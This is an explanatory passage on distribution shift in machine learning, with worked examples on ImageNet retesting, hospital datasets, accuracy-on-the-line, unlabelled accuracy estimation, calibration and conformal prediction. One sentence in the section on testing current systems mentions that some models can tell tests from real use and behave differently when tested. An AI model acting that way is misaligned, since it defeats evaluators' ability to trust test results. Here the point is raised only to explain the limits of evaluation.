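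Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Another suspect was adaptive overfitting, since researchers had been tuning models on the old test set for years. If that were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the scores were close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

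Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets probably came from different distributions, despite their efforts to match them.

They also found that small changes in how images were selected could produce such a difference. For every candidate image, they recorded the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its category. A test set with an average share of 0.73 gave the drop of about 12 points, one with an average of 0.85 gave a drop of 3 points, and one with 0.93 gave a rise of 2 points. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet the choice between them changed accuracy by about 14 points. Nearly all the convolutional networks they tested, then the standard kind of image classifier, had accuracies within a range of roughly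 that size.

The set with 0.73 was their best match for the original, which averaged 0.71. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that the match was worse than it looked. A share based on about ten workers is a noisy measurement, and the Flickr candidates had lower shares on average than ImageNet's images. A Flickr candidate with a high measured share was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image to have got it by luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The new images were unintentionally harder than the old ones, so most of the drop seems to come from the difficulty of drawing from the same P twice.

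### New hospitals, cameras and reviewers

Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets in which the shift arises in practice. In each one, they know which hospital, camera, person or region every case came from. These are some of their results for ordinary training:

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test cases | Measure | Comparison score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
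| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete a line of code | New code repositories | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

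(Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.)

These figures show that natural shifts can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several others where performance fell only modestly, including some shifts between users and over time in product and restaurant reviews. For Camelyon17, the comparison score comes from the training hospitals, so part of the 23-point gap may reflect harder slides in the test set.

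Methods designed for shifts mostly failed to help. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for cues that work equally well in every training environment, scored 64.2% on the new hospital in Camelyon17, against 70.3% for ordinary training. On the wildlife cameras it scored 15.1 against 31.0. The clear exception was CivilComments, where giving more weight to the group with the lowest accuracy raised that accuracy from 56% to 70%. Results have improved since. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues reported more than 90% on the Camelyon17 hospital after fine-tuning large pretrained models, which had already been trained on other data.

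### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

In medical research, external validation means testing a finished model on patients from an institution that played no part in developing it. A well-known example involves a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

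They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan team found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, which is a recall of 33%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, with a precision of 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were false. (A program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of the stays.)

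Epic's figure and Michigan's may differ partly because each defined a case of sepsis differently. The difference would then be partly a concept shift, since the same patient could count as a case under one definition but not the other. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. A hospital that does this gets a new function f. Neither figure applies to it, so the hospital has to run its own test.

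### Predicting the new score from the old one

The two ImageNet test sets suggest that a user might be able to predict a score on shifted data even when it is much lower than the original score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used such predictions as a baseline. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

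ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the old test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that is usual for ordinary models with the same acc₁.

Suppose model A scores 70% on the original ImageNet test and 62% on the new one, while model B scores 80% and 68%. Using the straight line above as β, the expected scores on the new test are 57.5% for A and 68.6% for B. A's effective robustness is therefore +4.5 points and B's is −0.6. Whatever the developers of A did differently seems to have helped with the shift. Effective robustness helps researchers compare training methods, but it is a poor guide to which model to use. A user whose images resemble the new test set should still choose B, because B scores higher on it.

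A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while making the model less accurate. On a test that used the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversarial alterations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Their accuracy dropped less because it was lower to begin with. Taori and colleagues compared some of these models with versions trained without the method, and found that the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the frames.

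Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, most techniques for improving robustness didn't help with natural shifts, even when they worked on artificial ones such as added noise. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. A model trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on shifts between datasets, but another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below zero. These gains are small compared with the original drop of more than ten points. Taori and colleagues mention an experiment in which people did about equally well on both ImageNet test sets, so it should be possible to do much better.

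### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. The models had old and new architectures and differed in the amount of training data and the length of training. For many pairs of old and shifted test sets, nearly all the models fell on a single line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores on a new version of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 98.4% on satellite images from later years.

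The line is straight only after a change of scale. A straight line through raw percentages would give a model with 15% on the old ImageNet test an accuracy of about −4% on the new one. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy to its probit, which is the number of standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution below which that share of the distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The relationship is then

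probit(new accuracy) = u × probit(old accuracy) + v

Recht and colleagues had described a simple way this could happen. They supposed that every image has a difficulty and every model a skill level, and that a model is more likely to be right the more its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties are normally distributed with the same spread in both test sets, and the new images are harder on average, every model's probit falls by the same amount. If it falls by 1, a model with 99% accuracy on the old set gets 91% on the new one, a model with 95% gets 74%, and a model with 90% gets 61%. The ranking stays the same, and the better models lose fewer percentage points. They offered this only as an illustration, since nobody has measured such difficulties directly.

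Where models' scores on the ordinary and shifted test sets fall along a line, a developer who has plotted a few dozen models can predict the next one's shifted score from its ordinary score alone. The older bound based on the divergence between two distributions can't do this, because it guarantees similar scores only when the distributions are similar. However, fitting the line requires labelled cases from the shifted distribution.

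### Where the line fails

On Camelyon17, accuracy on the familiar hospitals has no linear relationship with accuracy on the unseen one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the unseen one. Half of the test images contain tumours, so guessing would achieve 50%. A user who knew only that a model had scored 95% could not tell whether it would be among the best or useless in the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Altering the training images in many ways, to make the models less sensitive to such changes, reduced it considerably.

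The line relating accuracy on the original and shifted test sets can differ between groups of models. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on photographs from the same collection. The fit was also much closer for the pretrained models, with the line accounting for 88% of the variation, compared with 54% for the others. To predict a model's performance at a new camera, a user therefore needs to know something about its training as well as its test score. In other cases, including satellite images, pretraining made no difference to the line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with new camera positions, but not with images that are all taken from directly overhead.

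Even a simple shift can break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the figure rose to 93%. This agrees with a mathematical model in which they proved that a line appears. The proof also assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models being tested.

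People who build difficult test sets often violate that assumption on purpose. For example, ImageNet-A includes only images that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than this network did little better than chance on the set, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. This bend in the trend comes from the choice of network, and a different choice would have moved it.

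The most troubling exception is a negative relationship, in which models with better ordinary scores do worse under the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this with satellite images. They arranged the training data so that the geographic region helped to predict the correct label, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Of the more than 400 models they trained, those that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test set the higher their accuracy on the training distribution. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, though weaker, among models that had not fitted all the corrupted labels, for instance because training had stopped early.

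To fit a wrong label, a model has to give some weight to irrelevant details. If a picture of a dog is labelled "no dog", the animal's outline does not help the model fit that label, so it has to use something else, such as the texture of a carpet. Suppose that in a later photograph of a dog the outline contributes 3 points of evidence for "dog", and that the model also gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 irrelevant features. In familiar photographs these features vary in both directions and roughly cancel out. If a new camera moves all of them by one unit in the unfavourable direction, they subtract 5 points and the output changes to "no dog". With only 20 such features, they would subtract 1 point and the output would stay correct.

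More data can make this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, increasing a dataset from 10,000 images to a million increases the number of errors a model can memorise from 100 to 10,000. In a simplified experiment, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets improved ordinary accuracy but reduced accuracy under the shift, a drop that an ordinary test score would not reveal. It is unclear how common this inverse relationship, the "wrong line", is in practice. Half the labels in the satellite experiment could be corrupted, whereas one estimate puts ImageNet's error rate at about 6%. The effect also required an irrelevant cue and a model that had memorised the noise.

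### Does one shifted test predict another?

Researchers who find that a model does well on one shifted test set often conclude that it has learned the task properly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether such a model also does well on other shifted sets. They used natural language inference, in which a model judges how two sentences are logically related, for example whether "an animal is indoors" follows from "a dog is asleep on the sofa". They fine-tuned language models on one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, using at most 128 examples. At intervals during training, they tested each model on the dataset it was learning from and on seven others.

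Simply correlating the scores on two shifted sets would be misleading. As a model learns the task, its scores tend to rise everywhere, so almost any two sets will appear to be related. Boglioni and colleagues removed this common cause in three steps:

1. For each shifted set, they fitted a curve that predicts the model's score there from its score on the familiar dataset at the same moment in training.
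2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If the curve predicts 70% and the model gets 74%, the remainder is +4 points. This is much like effective robustness, but for one model at different stages.
3. They correlated the remainders for each pair of shifted sets. The result is called a partial correlation.

If doing well under one shift reflected a general grasp of the task, most of these correlations would be positive. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Some pairs of test sets had a strong positive correlation and others a negative one, and the sign for a given pair could differ between models. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made little difference.

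The plain scores also vary a great deal. The largest model in the OPT family, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on SNLI after training on it. It scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Guessing would score 50% on either MNLI or PAWS. The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 84.1% on MNLI and 69.6% on PAWS. OPT did better on a set of science questions, scoring 76.8% to OLMo 2's 60.7%. Someone who had tested only on MNLI would have considered the two models nearly equal.

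This is good evidence against relying on a single shifted test, but it covers only one task and two families of models, from 2022 and 2024. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the models' earlier training data included the test sets. Their partial correlations also compare stages in the training of one model, and some of the variation between stages may be noise. Accuracy on the line is a pattern across many different models, so the two findings are compatible. Better models may tend to do better on every shifted set, even if a stage of training that happens to score well on one set is little more likely to score well on another.

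Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked a broader question about more than 500 image models. They measured five properties:

- accuracy on the training distribution
- accuracy under a distribution shift
- resistance to adversarial alterations
- how well the model's stated confidence matches its success rate
- how well it flags inputs outside its intended domain

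They found these measures to be "largely independent of each other", with a few exceptions that seemed specific to particular datasets. According to a summary published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nearly every change to training they tried improved only one measure. The most promising exception was starting from a pretrained model, which raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

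The independence of the first two measures seems to conflict with accuracy on the line. One possible reason is that Miller and colleagues tested models ranging from very weak to very strong, and a trend is easier to see across a wide range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals. Another possible reason is that one of the three tasks in the study that found the measures independent was finding cancer in medical images, and Camelyon17, a task of the same kind, shows no linear trend.

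CSET concludes from the study that if improving results on one measure usually has no effect on the others, it may also have no effect on what nobody has measured, including performance in actual use.

### The sample size is the number of sites

Camelyon17 contains 455,954 tissue images from only five hospitals. If the images were independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's bound would put a test score on all of them within 0.2 points of the true accuracy. But most of the uncertainty about accuracy at a sixth hospital comes from differences between hospitals, such as how each stains its slides, and more images from the same five would not reduce it.

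Suppose that developers test a finished model in five hospitals it has never seen, with so many patients in each that we can ignore the error within hospitals. It scores 72%, 80%, 88%, 88% and 92%. The mean is 84% and the standard deviation between hospitals is 8 points. If we treat the hospitals as a random sample and assume that accuracies are roughly normally distributed across hospitals, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth is

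mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here s is the standard deviation, k is the number of hospitals, and t is a multiplier that corrects for estimating s from so few hospitals. For five hospitals t is 2.78, so the margin is 2.78 × 8 × 1.095, or about 24 points. The developers can tell a sixth hospital to expect a result between 60% and 100%. The interval for the average over all such hospitals is narrower, at about 10 points either way, but the average matters little to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

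Testing in 50 hospitals, with the same standard deviation, reduces the margin for the next one to about 16 points. It can't fall much further, because hospitals differ. With two hospitals the formula gives a margin of about 125 points, which is useless, and with one hospital s can't be calculated. The official test in Camelyon17 uses a single unseen hospital, so the improvement from 70% to over 90% was measured only there. The Michigan study of the sepsis model also covers one institution. That is enough to refute the claim that the model works well everywhere, but not to establish how well it works in a typical hospital.

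A rougher calculation avoids the assumption about normality. If the sixth hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the other five, it has a one in six chance, or about 17%, of being the worst of the six. The developers would have to test 19 hospitals to reduce the chance that the next is worse than all of them to 5%. Both calculations depend on the tested hospitals being a fair sample, and hospitals that share data with researchers may well differ from those that don't.

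For claims about new kinds of shift, Boglioni and colleagues' seven test sets likewise amount to seven observations, however many sentences each contains. For the OPT model trained on SNLI, the seven scores have a mean of 64% and a standard deviation of 14 points, so the prediction interval for an eighth set would extend about 37 points either side of the mean. Even that interval is optimistic, because it treats the seven sets as a random sample from a population of shifts that nobody has defined.

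### Testing current systems

Shifted test sets go out of date as models learn from more data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines standard benchmarks in which a model trains on some styles of image, such as cartoons, and is tested on others. It reports that a common measure of unfamiliarity does not separate these styles well, and that CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, does well on the benchmarks without further training. Contamination of its training data may be part of the reason. Shifts still cause problems for large models, which did poorly on the benchmark by Lin and colleagues.

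The available tests may not include tasks long enough to measure the most capable systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A claim that a model can handle week-long projects therefore goes beyond the tested range, as would a claim about infrared images if the developers had tested only on albums.

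Some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. If they do, their test results are not representative of their behaviour in use, however many cases or sites the test includes.

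## Estimating performance without labels, and detecting unfamiliar cases

A company that connects the dog classifier to a new wildlife camera will soon have thousands of new images but no correct labels for them. It also has the classifier and the old labeled test set. Researchers have proposed many ways to use all of these to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new images. Other methods try to identify the individual images that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

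### Reweighting the old cases

Importance weighting reuses the old test cases but changes how much each one counts. The weight of a case is the ratio of its input's probability in the new setting to its probability in the old one:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose the classifier got 882 of the old test set's 900 daylight photographs right, and 70 of its 100 night photographs. If half the new camera's images are taken at night, each daylight photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted number of correct outputs is 490 + 350 = 840, out of a total weight of 1,000. The estimated accuracy is therefore 84%, the average of the two success rates, 98% and 70%.

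The price is a loss of precision, because 100 night photographs now carry half the total weight. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

As a rule of thumb, the estimate is about as precise as one based on 360 labelled images from the new camera. If the old test set had contained only ten night photographs, the effective sample size would be about 40.

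Real images differ in far more ways than day and night, and estimating the ratio for every possible image is very hard. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common shortcut of estimating weights only for groups of cases that differ in how well the model does on them.

The method assumes that P(y|x) stays the same, so that a night photograph of a given kind is as likely to contain a dog as before. It also assumes that every kind of input in the new setting occurs in the old one. If the new camera takes infrared images and the old test set has none, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and there are no labelled infrared cases to weight more heavily.

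The first assumption can fail without any sign in the inputs. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated how well language models would do on altered versions of problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others made the problems require different reasoning. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the differences they could observe, but the estimates were still too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, especially where the reasoning changed. The researchers propose a worst-case bound, but using it requires a plausible value for how much the unobserved differences matter.

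### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can reliably estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs without making assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that, even with unlimited data, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine this accuracy only if they also determine how likely each label is to be correct for each new input. Estimating a given classifier's accuracy is in that sense as hard as finding the best possible classifier, which earlier theorems had shown to be impossible without assumptions.

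Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with a covariate shift and a label shift that nobody can tell apart. In a simpler version of their example, a classifier outputs "dog" whenever an image contains a four-legged outline, and the only thing recorded about each image is whether it contains one. Half the test images contained a dog. The classifier output "dog" for 90% of those and for 30% of the rest, so its accuracy was 80% and it output "dog" for 60% of all images. On images from the new camera, it outputs "dog" for only 36%.

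If this is a covariate shift, outlines have become rarer but mean what they did before. In testing, 75% of "dog" outputs and 87.5% of "no dog" outputs were right, so the new accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%. If it is a label shift, dogs have become rarer but look the same. Dogs must then appear in 10% of the new images, since 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%, and the new accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a reason to prefer one figure must come from something other than the images' outlines. Knowing that the new camera points at an empty field, for example, favours the second figure.

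### Confidence and calibration

Most other estimators start from the classifier's confidence. A neural network computes a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The confidence is usually the largest of these numbers. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, a calibrated classifier correctly labels 80% of the images to which it assigns a confidence of 80%.

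Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence (*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, 2025). Suppose 600 outputs have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 91%, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 percentage points.

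If a classifier were calibrated on the new images, its average confidence on them would equal its accuracy, so its accuracy could be estimated without labels. But calibration, like accuracy, can change from one distribution to another. Developers usually calibrate a classifier by temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images from the old setting. Garg and colleagues used average confidence to estimate accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet, and the estimates were off by about 18 points before temperature scaling and 6 points after.

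Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration deteriorates under distribution shift even where accuracy partly holds up. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), later work found that larger models and larger training corpora tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. This hasn't removed the problem. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of video-language models to judge when a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. With the threshold carried over from the familiar data, it judged 14% of the benchmark's cases correctly, compared with 87% with a threshold chosen for the benchmark. Temperature scaling can't repair this kind of error, because it changes the confidences but not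 which cases fall on each side of a fixed threshold.

Confidence estimators for language models have a similar weakness. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) concludes that estimators trained on labelled questions learn which kinds of training question are easy, and that this doesn't transfer to new kinds of question. Signals from the model's own answer, such as how improbable its words were, need no such training. But across the 36 combinations of model and dataset in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two existing methods that use no labels had larger calibration errors where the models were less accurate, which is where users most need a warning.

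Applying the same confidence correction to every class can also hide opposite errors. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note that classifiers trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about that class and underconfident about rare ones. They calibrate each class separately, which also lets them estimate precision and recall. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks.

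### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, asks less of the classifier than calibration does. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images from the old setting and record its accuracy, say 95%.
2. Find the confidence that 95% of those images exceed. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Run the classifier on the new images and count how many exceed 0.62. If 81% do, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

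The proportion of images below the threshold has to match the proportion the classifier gets wrong, but they need not be the same images. The method assumes that a threshold that achieves this match on the old images will also do so on the new ones.

That assumption held well for many shifts. On the natural variants of ImageNet, accuracy estimates from the better version of the method were off by less than one point on average. The estimates were much worse when classifiers were trained on some subcategories of each broad category and tested on others, as would happen if a dog classifier were trained on Labradors and huskies and tested only on greyhounds. They were then off by about 7 to 18 points on average, depending on the dataset, although rival methods did worse.

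Garg and colleagues use a simplified case to help explain when the threshold still works on new data. A classifier relies partly on a genuine cue, such as a dog's outline, and partly on a misleading one, such as its leash. If leashes become less closely associated with dogs, accuracy falls, but the share of images above the threshold falls with it, so the estimate stays correct. If the clearest outlines disappear instead, the method overestimates accuracy. A company would need to know which change had occurred before relying on the estimate.

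### Agreement on the line

Models' accuracies on old and shifted test sets often fall along a line, but fitting that line takes labels from the shifted set. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit it without them. Whenever the accuracies of neural networks fell along a line, so did the rates at which pairs of networks gave the same output, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. One can measure agreement on unlabelled images, which gives a simple procedure:

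1. Take several networks trained for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on the old labelled images.
2. For every pair, measure how often they agree on the old images and on the new ones.
3. Convert these rates to probits and fit a line through the pairs.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's old accuracy into an estimate of its new one.

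The agreement line for the rebuilt ImageNet test set had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80% accuracy on the original set has a probit of 0.842, so its predicted probit on the rebuilt set is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, or an accuracy of about 71%. The line fitted with labels, which has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, predicts about 69%.

An unusual advantage of this method is that users can check, without labels, for signs that its estimate is unreliable. On Camelyon17, accuracy on the familiar hospitals poorly predicts accuracy on the unseen one, and the agreement rates didn't fall along a line either, so a user could have known to distrust the estimate. A refined version of the method was off by about 5 points there, compared with about 12 for average thresholded confidence. On most shifts where the linear pattern held, the refined version was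 off by two points or less.

Nobody has fully explained why the two lines coincide, and they don't coincide for other kinds of model, such as random forests. Agreement is also uninformative when every network makes the same mistake, such as classifying foxes as dogs.

Such shared mistakes are more likely now that developers often adapt one large pretrained model instead of training several from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that lightly fine-tuned copies of one model agreed too much on shifted data when they differed only in the order or selection of their training examples. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values made the lines match again. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, this reduced the average relative error of the estimates from about 37% to 15%.

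### Tests on language models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested average thresholded confidence on nine language models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, using ten benchmarks of mathematics and science questions. They replaced a classifier's confidence with measures of entropy, the model's uncertainty about each successive word or word fragment. They set the threshold on one to four benchmarks and estimated accuracy on the others. The median error was 8 points for the best version and 20 points for the worst.

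The choice of labelled benchmarks mattered more than the details of the estimator. The paper's own, more elaborate estimator had median errors of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when trained on one benchmark, and 6 to 16 points when trained on four. Training sets with a mix of easy and hard questions worked best, presumably because they include enough examples of both success and failure. With errors of this size, an estimator can identify a subject in which a model does badly, but often can't tell which of two models is better when their accuracies differ by five points.

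Agreement is less trustworthy for language models than Baek and colleagues' results might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, and that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

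These findings undermine the practice of treating an answer as correct because several models give it. They don't directly contradict agreement on the line, which relies on how agreement changes between two datasets rather than how high it is.

Measuring how often a model agrees with itself when asked the same question repeatedly gives mixed results as a way to estimate its accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that self-agreement was a positive but weak predictor of correctness. It was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found financial questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer under every prompt variation tested. No measure of agreement can detect such errors. Yet in *CancerGUIDE* (2025),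 which tested models on cancer treatment guidelines, a model's self-agreement tracked its accuracy well, while combining answers across models made the estimates worse. Whether agreement predicts accuracy seems to depend on the subject, and finding out requires some labelled answers from that subject.

Developers also use one language model to judge another's answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 62% of the answers to a new set of questions, the accuracy a satisfies 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.62, which gives a = 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction remains unbiased when the model's accuracy changes, provided the judge's two error rates don't. If the new questions are so hard that the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers, the same 62% acceptance rate corresponds to a true accuracy of 44%.

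A few labels from the new setting can correct any of these estimates. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) discusses methods of this kind, including prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a company might have a label-free accuracy estimate of 84% for 10,000 images and label a random sample of 200. If the estimator gives 85% for those 200 but the model is right on only 76%, the company subtracts the nine-point difference from 84% and reports 75%. The result is unbiased even if the estimator is poor, though it will be less precise.

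### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single output with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee does not require the model to be accurate or calibrated.

Suppose a classifier must choose between Labrador, husky and beagle, and 99 labelled images were kept out of its training. Each image's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct breed, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The 90th smallest score might be 0.8. For a new image, the prediction set then includes every breed whose score would be at most 0.8, meaning a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier gives Labrador 55%, beagle 30% and husky 15%, the set is Labrador and beagle.

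The guarantee assumes that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct breed. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but the sets are larger and less useful.

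The 90% is an average over possible images and possible sets of calibration images. If nine in ten images are taken in daylight, coverage of 94% by day and 54% by night averages to 90%, but a night photograph still gets only 54%. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, without giving sets too large to be informative. A developer can still guarantee coverage for each of a few groups, such as day and night, by calibrating on each group separately.

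Under distribution shift, even average coverage can fall below the guaranteed level. In the same example, coverage would be 74% if the camera took half its images at night. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee under covariate shift by weighting the calibration scores with the same ratio w(x) that importance weighting uses. The method also gives the new image a weight, and it returns every label if that image's share of the total weight is more than 10%. This reflects the uncertainty about an image unlike nearly all the calibration images, but the user learns nothing about the breed.

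The weighted guarantee requires known weights and an unchanged P(y|x), so it shares the main difficulties of importance weighting. Li and colleagues also point out that conformal sets don't directly show how accurate the underlying model is, which is what the estimators above try to measure.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could also set unfamiliar images aside for a person to examine. The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags an input if the classifier's highest softmax probability is below some threshold. This requires almost no extra computation and often works. But Du (2025) explains in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* that models trained only to minimize errors on familiar data can be overconfident about unfamiliar data, because nothing in their training discourages it.

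Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Scores of 10, 7 and 6 for three breeds produce the same probabilities as scores of 3, 0 and −1, with 94% for the first breed. If familiar dogs usually produce a top score near 10, a top score of 3 suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 to detect such images, is the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials. It is about 10.1 for the first set of scores and 3.1 for the second. Other methods measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's learned feature space. Du's methods train the network to recognise artificial outliers, including unusual images produced by an image generator.

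Researchers usually score a detector in two ways. One is the AUROC, which the Michigan team also used for the sepsis model. Here it is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. The other is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good detector, just as most "dog" outputs were wrong on the camera where only 1% of images contained a dog.

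Detecting a change across a batch of images can be easier than judging a single image. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) simulated a stream of images in which the share from unfamiliar categories rose from 1% to between 2% and 25%. Comparing the spread of scores in each batch of 100 images with the normal spread detected the change much better than tracking the average confidence.

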